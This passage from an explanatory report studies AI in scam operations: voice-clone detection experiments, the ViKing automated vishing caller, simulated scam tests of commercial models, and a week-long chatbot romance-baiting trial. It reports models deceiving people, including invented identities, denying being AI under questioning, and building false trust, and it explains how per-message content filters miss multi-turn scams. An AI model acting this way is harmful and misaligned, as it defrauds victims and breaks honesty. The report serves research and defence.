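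Romance-baiting compounds have continued to recruit and build. In Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), Neal Jetton, who heads Interpol's cybercrime directorate, said that AI had made scam centres more efficient but that he had not seen a reduction in trafficking. He expects the number of "worker bees" to fall over time, while recruiters, engineers and the people who handle the money remain. AP (2026) reported at least two dozen new sites in Myanmar since the late-2025 crackdown, based on an anti-trafficking charity's analysis of satellite images.

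After the arrest of Chen Zhi, the alleged head of a scam syndicate in Cambodia, some compounds let foreign workers leave. The networks then turned to young Cambodians, according to VOD's *Scam Networks Turn to Young Cambodians as Crackdown Intensifies*. Compounds have also created a new job, the "AI model". Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation, describes advertisements for these human workers, who are expected to handle around a hundred live video calls a day.

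Models had not made operators redundant by mid-2026, though the compounds may still be automating more of their work, since a growing business can hire people and adopt models at the same time. If models eventually replace operators, trafficking may fall, but pressure on the syndicates may fall too. Experts told Fortune (2025) that foreign governments could lose interest once fewer of their citizens were at risk of being trafficked.

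### Police findings and phone scams

A United Nations policy brief from September 2025, summarised in TechRepublic's *Southeast Asia Scam Compounds Turn AI Into a Cybersecurity Threat*, lists voice cloning, deepfakes, multilingual chatbots and automated outreach among the tools organised crime groups use in Southeast Asia. This supports what the interviews report about the range of tools, but doesn't show how much of the groups' work involves each one.

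INTERPOL (2026) estimates that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. Even if the figure is accurate, AI may not account for the whole difference, because richer and better organised groups may be the first to adopt it. INTERPOL also warns that AI agents can plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns, but this does not show how many criminals have used them that way.

Public police cases of phone-scam call centres run on AI voice agents are hard to find. Recent raids have found human workers. In September 2026, police in Delhi arrested 11 people at a call centre that allegedly took about 1 billion rupees from Americans in a tech-support scam. The workers followed written scripts, according to The Hitavada's *Delhi call centre duping US victims of around Rs 100 cr busted* (2026). Investigators in Karachi arrested 273 people in one week, according to Rediff's *Pakistan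 Intensifies Raids On Illegal Call Centres* (2026).

Raids are a poor way to look for automated callers, though. Police can find a floor full of people on telephones because neighbours notice it and former employees talk. A few people running voice agents on rented servers could work from an ordinary flat, and might appear in police records only as the owners of some phone numbers and bank accounts.

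## Experiments with synthetic voices and automated scam calls

Police records contain little information about automated scam calls, so some researchers have staged such calls with volunteers and made-up secrets. Others have played recordings to listeners and asked which voices were real. Recordings can test whether a synthetic voice passes for a person, but researchers need a complete call to learn whether people will do what the voice asks.

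### Telling a synthetic voice from a real one

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could tell human voices from synthetic ones in the openings of scam calls. They wrote four scripts, in which the caller claimed to have found suspicious activity on a bank account, to work for the tax office, or to be awarding a lottery or game-show prize. Two American men recorded the scripts. The researchers generated the same words, including the "uh" and "um", with two ready-made voices from a commercial speech program, neither cloned from a particular person. Each script had a calm and an urgent version, which made eight human and eight synthetic clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two people in the United States listened to all 16 and labelled each one as AI or human, or said they were unsure.

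On average, they got 6 of the 16 clips right, or 37.5%. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human ones.

Chance accuracy is the score that guessing would produce. In a test with two possible answers and equal numbers of human and synthetic clips, that is about 50%, so listeners who score 50% are doing no better than guessing. A score far below 50% would suggest that they could hear a difference but misjudged which clips were human.

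Bhatti and colleagues report that their listeners did worse than chance, but the evidence for this is weak because they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. The listeners scored 37.5%, which is also what someone would score by answering "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessing at random on the rest. The results for individual clips imply that between 11% and 21% of the answers were "unsure". Excluding those, the listeners were right 42% to 47% of the time, which is much closer to guessing. The researchers also compared how often each listener answered "AI" for synthetic clips and for human ones, and found almost no difference, so these listeners could not tell the voices apart.

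The experiment was also small. All eight human clips came from two men reading aloud from scripts, in which someone else had written even the hesitations. If the men sounded stilted, that alone could explain why listeners so often mistook them for machines.

The listeners said they took pauses, audible breathing and emotion as signs of a person, and a very smooth or monotonous voice as a sign of a machine. These rules failed because the synthetic clips also contained hesitations, and some of the real speakers were monotonous. A few listeners reasoned from the situation instead, for instance that banks use automated callers. The nine of the 22 listeners who had taken cybersecurity training got 6.4 clips right on average, hardly more than the whole group.

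People have done somewhat better in other experiments. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners correctly identified a voice as AI-generated about 60% of the time. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment with English and Mandarin recordings in which the figure was about 73%, and hearing examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. The experiments used different voices and speech programs, so the gap between 37.5% and 73% does not show that listeners have become worse or that the software has improved.

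Even 73% would be of limited use on the phone, because most calls that seem to come from a relative really do. Suppose one such call in 100 uses a cloned voice, and a listener notices 60% of the clones but wrongly suspects 20% of the real callers. In 10,000 calls, the listener would catch 60 clones and suspect 1,980 genuine relatives. Only about 3% of the suspicions would be correct.

### Recognising a particular person

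A grandmother who gets a call for bail money wants to know whether the caller is her grandson, and is unlikely to wonder whether the voice is artificial. In a separate test of identity by Barrington and colleagues, listeners judged a clone to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. A clone can therefore succeed as an imitation without sounding fully natural.

The 80% should be judged against how often listeners also match two different people, and how often they fail to match two real recordings of one person. *VIPBench* (2026), a collection of 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, includes such comparisons. It paired clones with the speakers they imitated and with other speakers, and real recordings of different people with each other. Listeners picked the speaker's name from a list of four, and a voice counted as familiar if they chose correctly. This is a loose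 test, because a guess will be right a quarter of the time, and someone may recognise a name and a voice without knowing the person well.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, published in 2025, tested only voices that the listeners did not know. According to the paper, people probably have a detailed and robust memory of a partner's or friend's voice, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool them. Listeners are less reliable at recognising people they know only slightly, so a scammer would probably find it easier to imitate a grandson who rings twice a year, or a company director whom an employee has met once, than a husband or wife.

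Many phone scams do not require imitating a particular person's voice. The victim has never heard the supposed bank employee or technician before, so any plausible voice will do. Experiments with generic voices are more relevant to these scams than experiments with cloned voices.

### How a recording differs from a frightening call

People may be worse at detecting a cloned voice on a real call than in an experiment. Participants in a listening experiment know that some of the voices are artificial and can concentrate on the sound. Bhatti and colleagues also let theirs replay each clip once. Someone who hears that a grandson is in jail has no such warning and is mostly thinking about the news. A telephone line also removes some of the highest and lowest frequencies, and a poor connection adds gaps and distortion. These changes can hide both the flaws of a clone and the traits that make a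 real voice recognisable. A scammer can blame anything that still sounds odd on the line or on crying.

A live call also gives the victim some advantages. The victim can ask questions that an impostor may be unable to answer, such as the name of the family dog. A voice agent must also reply quickly enough and stop when interrupted. A scammer who speaks through voice-conversion software avoids the delays but still may not know the answers. Experiments with short clips leave out both the pressure of a live call and the chance to ask questions, so they can't show which matters more. Real cases seldom help, because victims rarely have a recording.

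### ViKing, a complete automated caller

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whole conversations in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. Vishing, or voice phishing, means tricking people by phone into revealing information or doing what the caller wants. The researchers built a voice agent, ViKing, from commercial services for speech recognition, speech synthesis and telephone calls, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to generate its replies.

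ViKing called 240 participants recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They had agreed in general to studies involving deception, but did not know that the callers were automated or that one of them would be malicious. Each participant played a secretary at an invented company, with a page of information about it, and received three calls in random order. In two, the caller had a harmless purpose, such as delivering a parcel. In the other, it posed as a business partner, a computer technician or a personnel officer to obtain the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number.

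The researchers ran the experiment four times, with 60 new people each time and progressively stronger warnings. The table shows how many people gave up the secret, calculated from the researchers' count of failed calls.

| What the "secretary" had been told | Phone number | Social security number | Password | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
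| Do not give confidential information to unknown callers | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Be especially careful, because callers have tricked the company before | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Overall, 124 people (52%) disclosed the secret. The general warning made almost no difference when the secret was a phone number, which people disclosed in 18 calls without the warning and 17 with it. Disclosures fell to 8 when the instructions listed direct phone numbers among the things to protect. Many secretaries had probably not thought of the number as confidential. Each group had only 20 people, but the results suggest that a warning works better when it names the information a scammer will ask for.

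Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off without refusing outright, for instance by suggesting an email or offering to transfer the call to a colleague. ViKing usually hung up at that point, though a human scammer might have tried again.

These percentages do not estimate how many people would fall for such a call at home, because the volunteers had no money or secrets of their own at stake and their job in the experiment was to help callers. Each volunteer had to take three calls, and the researchers excluded people who let an answering machine pick up. The volunteers' average age was 37 and the oldest was 68, so the group included few of the older people who lose so much to phone scams. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to the real world.

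They also had no human callers for comparison. A person with the same cover stories might have obtained more secrets or fewer, so the 52% doesn't measure how much a scam organisation would lose or gain by replacing its callers. Still, a voice agent built from ordinary commercial services could hold a conversation well enough to obtain a secret from many willing listeners.

### Noticing the machine and talking to it anyway

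Before learning that the callers were automated, 46% of the volunteers rated them above the midpoint of the credibility scale. Afterwards, 63% said the calls had been comparable to conversations with real people, or better, but 82% said they had realised they were talking to an AI immediately or after a few exchanges.

That last figure comes from people who had just been told the answer, and some of them may have overestimated how early they knew. Taken at face value, it means that about 43 people did not notice the AI early on. Even if all of them disclosed the secret, at least 81 of the 124 people who did so must have said they noticed. Some may have become suspicious only in a later call, but others probably knew and answered anyway. Companies use automated callers for legitimate purposes, so an artificial voice does not necessarily suggest a scam.

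People who rated the voice as more realistic were somewhat more likely to give up the secret, but the link was weak (a correlation of about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Trust in the caller's story may matter more than the voice. If so, teaching people to recognise synthetic speech would protect them less than the listening experiments suggest.

ViKing had obvious faults. In a quarter of the calls, it took more than 2.1 seconds on average to respond, leaving the line silent. In about half, its replies averaged over 15 seconds, although the researchers had instructed it to be concise. It sometimes interrupted people spelling out a password, and once introduced itself as Erika to a volunteer with the same name. When asked for details it did not have, it made up names, email addresses and phone numbers, which sometimes helped and sometimes gave it away. One volunteer ended the call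 after ViKing invented a name for the chief executive.

Successful calls were shorter than failed ones, which Figueiredo and colleagues took as a sign that long conversations give people more time to detect a scam. But success may have shortened the calls, since ViKing was supposed to end the call once it had the secret, and a person who resisted would stay on the line longer.

The experiment's technology is now dated, since its language model is from late 2023 and later models can take in and produce speech directly. However, the agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues timed in 2026 still had delays of two to three seconds. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, notes that Fang, Bowman and Kang built similar voice agents in 2024 that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. The hacker conference DEF CON now regularly holds an AI version of its competition in deceiving people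 by phone.

### Experiments in which software plays the victim

Testing scams on people is slow and raises ethical problems, so some researchers use simulated victims. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes a system that plans a scam conversation, remembers what the other party has said and adapts to resistance. Badhe tested it on simulated victims with different levels of resistance, using five kinds of scam, including fake prizes, fake job offers and callers posing as officials. He reports that the system produced convincing conversations, and that current models' safeguards, which often judge one message at a time, failed to stop scams that developed over many messages. The system could turn its replies into speech, but he evaluated only written transcripts and no person heard a call, so the results are about the safeguards rather than how victims respond.

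Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, tested whether ten commercially hosted models would carry out a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Each model played both seller and buyer in 120 text conversations, with buyers who ranged from trusting to very wary. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid in advance, typically by the third exchange.

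The 61% is an even poorer estimate of how often real people would fall victim than ViKing's 52%. Squire gave each artificial buyer a set of conditions under which it should pay, and told it that it was in a simulation. Three of the four kinds of buyer paid in about nine out of ten conversations in which the model playing the seller went along with the scam. The wariest kind required evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and paid in 21%. Some models invented a name or phone number to meet this requirement. ViKing had done the same with its volunteers, so a name given by a caller is weak proof of identity.

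The artificial buyers also behaved in ways that people would not. When Meta's Muse broke off the scam to warn the buyer, the same model in the buyer's role sometimes treated the warning as a malicious instruction to be ignored. Because each model played both sides, a high success rate could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

Squire's results are better evidence of what the models will agree to do. xAI's Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. Anthropic's Claude Opus rarely refused, but in 88 of its 120 it agreed that the buyer should pay only on delivery, which defeats the scam. Counting only refusals would make Claude Opus look much less safe than it was. In 472 conversations, the model playing the seller identified the situation as a possible scam, either in its messages or in the reasoning it generated before replying. The buyer still paid in 133 of these. In some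 of those, the model had reasoned that it intended to deliver the furniture, which it had no means of doing.

*Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested a longer chain of tasks. Models had to work through a simulated dating site, a social network and an email service, then send a message asking for a bank transfer. Nineteen models made ten attempts each. Of the 190 attempts, 21 reached the request for money, and all 21 used open models, which anyone can download and run (EconoTimes, *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests*, 2026). The researchers had programmed the targets to comply, so most failures came from the models' own limits or safeguards.

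Francis and colleagues conclude that the safeguards of the leading closed models held up well, but Squire found that two closed models, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, took part in every conversation. The results may differ because the scams did. Sellers ordinarily charge for delivery, so a scam that does the same is harder to recognise than a new romance that ends in a request for a bank transfer. A safeguard that stops one kind of fraud may therefore do little against another.

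### What an automated conversation costs

ViKing's malicious calls lasted just under two minutes on average and cost $0.39 each. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of that cost and the language model for about 17%, so cheaper language models alone could have reduced the price of a call only slightly.

At that rate, an hour of talking cost almost $13, while the purchase price of a trafficked worker in a scam compound can come to about $14 a day. But a scammer could run many copies of a voice agent at once and pay only while they were talking.

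Figueiredo and colleagues divided the cost per call by the success rate to get a cost per secret of $0.50 for people who had received no warning and $1.16 for those who had received the strongest warning. The paper's conclusion gives slightly lower figures, but these two follow from its data. Real scammers would pay more because they call strangers. If one call in 500 succeeded and every call lasted as long as in the experiment, each success would cost about $190. Most strangers would hang up sooner, which would lower that figure. The scammer would also still need to find a way to turn a stolen password into money.

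Text is far cheaper. Squire spent $18.12 on all 1,200 conversations, including the buyers' side, or about 2.5 cents per payment. Four of the models cost less than half a cent per payment. These amounts are negligible compared with a delivery fee of $35 or $70. The scammer would still need marketplace accounts that moderators do not delete, people who answer the advertisement and somewhere to receive the money, and Squire's figure does not include these.

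EconoTimes puts the average cost of the simulated romance scams at about $0.30 per attempt. Francis and colleagues calculate that mid-sized open models could make such scams more than 90% cheaper than human labour. This contradicts scam workers who said in early 2025 that people were cheaper, but the two claims concern different amounts of work. A real target may take weeks of messages, and may lose interest or report the profile, while a target programmed to agree needs little courtship. The 90% figure is best read as an estimate for the chatting and clicking alone, at 2026 prices, when everything goes well.

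### Why the losses remain unmeasured

No ethical experiment can measure how much money automated callers would take from people. Researchers would have to deceive people without their consent and let them hand over their money. Returning it would not undo the fear or shame. People who knew their money was safe would not be making the same decision.

Researchers therefore measure an earlier step, such as how people judge a voice or whether they disclose a fake password. After that step, the victim may still ring a relative or the bank may block the payment before any money is lost. A scam that begins with a fake bank call can also continue for several days, with a second and third caller, while ViKing's calls were limited to ten minutes. Obtaining a password within that limit does not show that a voice agent could keep someone frightened and obedient for a week.

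Researchers could make a better comparison without taking anyone's money. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest using ViKing in a company's security training, calling employees during their normal work. If the company randomly assigned employees to either a human caller or a voice agent, both using the same cover story, the difference in disclosures between the two groups would isolate the effect of automation. Gressel and colleagues made this kind of comparison for romance-baiting, between a chatbot and human operators, but using text.

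## A week-long test of a chatbot against human operators

In early 2025, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers spend a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were people. One partner was a university employee. The other was an agent, a program that used language models to write replies and decide when to send them. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. The volunteers rated the agent higher on trust, and more of them installed the app it recommended.

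### How the test worked

The researchers recruited 36 people from the first author's university community and related networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten of the other 32 withdrew, which left 14 women and 8 men from 12 countries. The volunteers thought the study was about how people form relationships online. They had to chat with each partner in English, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day. At the end, the researchers told them that one partner was an AI and offered to delete their data.

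Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, though each had its own topics and life story. The agent posed as someone of the opposite sex to the volunteer, either a 31-year-old software engineer from Mumbai or a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. The chats stayed platonic. The agent began with icebreakers, moved on to food, work and childhood memories, and on day 4 pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On day 5, it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app, in preparation for the request on day 7.

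Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the replies, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat. Before each reply, the agent gave Claude the persona, the day's plan, the summaries and the latest messages. The agent delayed its answers and stayed offline at night. After a long silence, it used a model to judge whether the volunteer had said goodbye or might welcome another message. Other software made the replies shorter and less polished.

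The agent still made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself a second time. People accepted the excuse that it was forgetful that day.

### Trust scores

At the end of the week, the volunteers rated both partners on 13 statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The statements came from three established questionnaires, one of which produces two scores. The agent's average was higher on all four scores.

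| Scale | What the statements are about | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep a promise | 0.076 |
| Emotional trust | Whether it is safe to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Trust online | Whether the volunteer felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Connection | Whether the chats left the volunteer happier or less lonely | 0.020 |
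| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.007 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if people in general trusted both kinds of partner equally. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so the differences in reliableness and trust online are not significant. Running five tests raises the chance that at least one p-value will be low by luck. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.01 here. The differences in emotional trust and the overall score are still significant at that threshold, but the difference in connection is not.

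The agent averaged 3.78 overall and the human partners averaged 3.31, according to Greenberg's (2026) WIRED article *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*. With 22 people and a p-value of 0.007, the 95% confidence interval for that gap runs from about 0.14 to 0.80 points, so the agent's advantage could be slight or large.

Some of the statements measure how much people enjoyed the chats. A person can feel less lonely after a conversation without being willing to trust the other party with their savings. Romance-baiting depends on getting people from one to the other, and the request to install an app was meant to test that step.

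### The request to install an app

The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about 10 people) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 18% (about 4). Gressel and colleagues call the agent's rate significantly higher but give no statistical test.

Because the same 22 people received both requests, a significance test has to compare the number who installed only the agent's app with the number who installed only the human partner's. The result is significant only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's. In that case, six people installed only the agent's app and nobody installed only the human partner's, which gives a p-value of 0.03. The p-value would be 0.07 if three of the four installed both apps, and 0.18 if none of them did.

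The two partners also recommended different apps. The human partner suggested a puzzle game, while the agent asked for help with a productivity app that its persona claimed to have worked on. A person may install a friend's project as a favour but ignore a game, whether a human or an agent is asking. The researchers told Greenberg that identical requests would have made the volunteers suspicious. They could still have had the agent recommend the game to half of the volunteers and the productivity app to the other half, with the human partners doing the reverse. Each volunteer would have received two different requests, and any difference between the apps would have cancelled out.

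Installing a free app from an official store is also a much smaller step than sending money to a trading platform. Gressel and colleagues say the 46% reflects trust in the experiment and does not predict financial losses.

### Where the agent's advantage may have come from

Gressel and colleagues report that the volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, or 2.3 to 4 times as many as they sent to the human partners. One volunteer called the agent's company "almost addictive", and another praised the agent as a good listener. But the agent was built to restart conversations, and people tend to trust someone more when they spend more time with them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the agent's message quality from the effect of how much attention it gave.

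That distinction may not matter much to a scam organisation, because a model can give every victim the same attention while an operator has to divide it among dozens of chats. It matters more for the claim that language models are better than people at building trust. Volunteers who chatted with both partners at once may also have compared them, so a dull human partner would have made the agent look better.

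The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training over two days and chatted with the volunteers as part of their regular work. Greenberg reports that the researchers described the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but six hours of training hardly makes someone an expert. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers might have done better, because they have months of practice and, if they are working under forced labour, a desperate motive to succeed. However, some operators are new and paste from scripts, and they might have done no better than the university staff.

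The paper doesn't mention the human partners using a language model. Operators in the compounds already use ChatGPT to draft and polish their messages, so some of the model's warmth may be reaching victims through them. The more relevant comparison would be between an agent and an operator who uses a model. If the two built equal trust, full automation would mainly let a company handle more victims.

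Ten of the 32 people who began the main study did not finish. Gressel and colleagues attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest and report no harm. But a scammer would also have failed to hold the people who lost interest. Counting all ten as refusing both requests lowers the installation rates to 31% for the agent and 13% for the human partners.

The daily minimum of 15 minutes hides the same problem among those who stayed. A stranger who receives a "wrong number" text can ignore it, and most targets drop out early. The volunteers had agreed to reply every day, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent would do in the Hook. It is a better test of the Line, although seven days is short for a stage that normally lasts weeks or months. Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers were probably more familiar with digital technology than typical victims, which would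 make the agent's success more worrying. But the volunteers had also joined a university study, so they had good reason to assume their partners were safe.

### Whether the volunteers suspected an AI

When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the agent must have left signs that people could recognise.

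Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias. In their view, the volunteers noticed oddities during the week and explained them away, then reinterpreted them after learning that an AI was involved. Scam victims often describe something similar. One volunteer wondered whether the agent was an AI because its answers were so caring, and asked whether it was using AI to write them. The agent said it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. According to Greenberg, only one person concluded without help that a partner was an AI, and some were shocked to find out.

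More people may also have suspected the agent without saying so. They had agreed to talk to it every day, would receive a small payment for finishing, and may have thought it rude to accuse a partner of being a machine. A questionnaire before the study had asked which AI assistants they used, which could have made them wonder whether a partner was an AI. In the phone experiment with ViKing, most volunteers said afterwards that they had recognised the AI early, and many had still given it a secret.

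Which explanation is right matters for a real scam, because someone who believes in the persona may go on to invest, while someone who privately suspects a bot might install a harmless app to be helpful but refuse to send money. The volunteers could have been asked before the reveal how likely they thought it was that each partner was automated, which would have helped to tell the explanations apart.

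Despite the volunteers' high score, a victim given only a general warning might not identify a chatbot as easily. The volunteers knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI and could compare them directly. A person with a single new online friend has no second partner for comparison and doesn't know whether the friend is an AI.

### A larger experiment on closeness

Outside researchers cannot repeat the week-long test exactly, because Gressel and colleagues withheld the agent's code and instructions to prevent misuse. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in a larger experiment with 492 students in Germany. They registered their hypotheses in advance and reported the results in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*.

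Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a simulated partner of the same gender. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by one of six real students or by Google's PaLM 2, which had generated six fictional students. Some students received small-talk questions and others more personal ones. Afterwards, each student chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner.

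In the first part of the study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human. After personal questions, those who had read PaLM 2's answers felt closer to their partner than those who had read human answers (averages of 4.48 and 3.85, p = 0.028). After small talk, human answers scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), but the difference was not significant. Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that people would do better than AI, particularly on personal subjects.

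The researchers think PaLM 2's advantage came from self-disclosure. Its answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and relationships, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. The agent in the week-long test also gave more personal details as the days passed, including an invented bereavement. Students writing to a stranger have reasons to hold back that don't apply to a fictional character.

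The study by Kleinert and colleagues supports the finding that text from a language model can create closeness at least as well as text from ordinary people. It provides no evidence about conversation, because the partner's answers were fixed regardless of what the participant wrote. The study also included a game in which participants could entrust real money to their partner, but 47% sent the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

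In a second part of the study, telling people that their partner was an AI lowered average closeness after personal questions from 4.17 to 3.72, whether the answers really came from a person or from PaLM 2. Disclosing that a model is an AI would therefore probably make it less effective in scams, although people still felt closer to a partner described as an AI after the exchange than before it.

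### Asking a model whether it is an AI

In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues checked whether models would admit to being AI. They gave GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's persona and instructions, which included keeping its identity secret. They asked each model five questions, 20 times each, in separate sessions. The questions ranged from a simple query to an appeal that such deception was unethical. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

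The test used questions that an ordinary user might ask and did not include long interrogations. It still shows that a victim could not rely on a direct question to expose a chatbot. The dating-app studio that Anthropic caught in 2026 had given Claude a similar instruction, so this use also occurs outside the laboratory.

The researchers repeated the test with newer models in 2026. Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the questioner called the deception unethical and demanded an admission. When simply asked, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of the conversations and Claude never did. Two of the three models had therefore improved, but only in response to a kind of question that a trusting victim is unlikely to ask.

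Gressel and colleagues suggest that users could instead set tasks that people do better than language models do, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. Any particular puzzle may stop working as models improve, and a scam company could have a person answer it, just as some already bring in a stand-in for a video call.

### Why content filters missed the romance chats

Developers who build software on a language model can add a content filter, a separate program that checks messages for harmful material. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They judged it unethical to send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they used GPT-4.1 to generate 1,000 dialogues. The romance-baiting dialogues covered seven days of the Hook and the Line, with 30 to 50 messages a day. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of them for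 realism.

The filters checked every message, and the researchers counted a dialogue as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it. The table shows the share of dialogues each filter flagged.

| Type of dialogue (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
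| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

Gressel and colleagues classed every flag on a romance dialogue as a false positive, so the 18.8% should not be read as partial success. In one case, OpenAI's filter had labelled a playful remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) explain in their *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, a guide to rerunning the filter tests, that a language model made these judgements based on whether the flagged content was harmful. The dialogues were scams, so a filter could flag a scam conversation and still get no credit because its reason was wrong.

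The length of the dialogues may explain many of these flags. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand will flag about 19% of 210-message dialogues, which is close to the rate for OpenAI's filter. It would also flag conversations between real couples who text each other all week at a similar rate.

OpenAI's and Google's filters screen mainly for abusive or toxic language and also missed the tax and shopping scams, so their failure to flag romance-baiting is little evidence that it is unusually hard to detect. Llama Guard 3's results are more informative because its categories include non-violent crimes and it caught nearly all the tax scams.

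A tax scam contains threats and urgent demands for payment, so a single message can be enough to identify it. In the Line, an operator asks whether the victim has eaten, sympathises about a bad day and wishes them good night. Friends and couples send the same messages. A filter that examines messages one at a time can't tell the difference, because any rule strict enough to catch the operator would also flag friends and couples.

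Useful evidence of a scam, such as unusually fast intimacy that leads to talk of investments, is spread over the whole relationship, so Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a conversation over time. But if a person takes over at the Sinker stage, the request for money may never pass through the AI company's systems. Even software that checks the entire automated chat would then have only the friendly part to check.

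An AI company has evidence that these filters did not use. It can see the instructions that tell a model to hide its identity and follow a plan for building trust, and when one customer runs thousands of personas. The filter tests therefore show how little a standard add-on contributes, but they don't measure what a company could find by examining a whole account.

### How AI companies responded

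Gressel and colleagues reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. When Greenberg asked about them a year later, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic said that its rules forbid scams and impersonating a human, that the Claude model in the experiment was no longer available, and that the company had since added systems for detecting fraud. Anthropic also runs a romance-scam test before each launch, and Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout 97% of the simulated conversations.

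The researchers objected that the 97% probably covers complete scams, including the appeal for money, rather than the friendly stage they had studied. Anthropic's publications give this some support. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes tests of long conversations in which a second model plays a user with a set persona, aims and tactics. Anthropic describes a romance-scam test of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, in which the requests began as legitimate and became more suspicious.

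In a test like Anthropic's, the user is the would-be scammer, whose requests can reveal the plan, but in the week-long experiment the person writing to Claude was the victim, whose messages were innocent. So a model could do well in Anthropic's test and still befriend a victim when a customer instructs it to.

The same distinction helps explain why other research has found models fairly unhelpful to fraudsters. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for the UK's AI Security Institute in scenarios involving romance scams, identity theft and impersonating a chief executive. In each scenario, they sent a fixed series of 12 requests, from planning the fraud to avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Another model graded each response from 1 to 6.

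Responses were scored on how usable their material was, and 88.5% scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Models were more helpful when the requests looked innocent. Overall, 5.6% of responses scored 4 or more, meaning the material was ready to use. The share was 22.5% for two open models that other developers had retrained to remove their safeguards. One of these two models wrote backstories for dating profiles while advising the user to be honest and not invent a persona.

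A scam company that already has playbooks needs someone to conduct the conversation, not a model to explain how the fraud works. Mai and colleagues did not test whether a model could conduct one. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model play the scammer and another the victim. Many of these conversations broke down because safeguards activated or a model stopped playing its role. The agent in the week-long test had an easier task because it didn't have to ask for anything until the last day.

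Anthropic reports that Opus 5's remaining failures in several areas were concentrated in requests presented as mock-ups, fiction or role-play. An agent with an invented life story is also playing a role, but the person it talks to does not know that. To test this use directly, a company would have to give the model such a persona, simulate an unsuspecting victim, and measure how often the model refuses to continue or admits it is an AI.

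## How AI decoys are built, and how they did in laboratory tests

The best-known phone decoy, Lenny, contains no AI. It is a set of 16 recordings of a man imitating a rambling old man, which a phone server plays in a fixed order to anyone who calls. People who get an unwanted call can transfer it to Lenny for free. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) studied one popular installation in *Using chatbots against voice spam*. The software doesn't recognise speech. It waits until the caller has been silent for 1.55 seconds, then plays the next recording. If the caller says nothing for seven seconds, it plays "Hello?" until they speak. After the sixteenth recording, it repeats the last 12 for as long as the caller stays.

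### How long Lenny held callers

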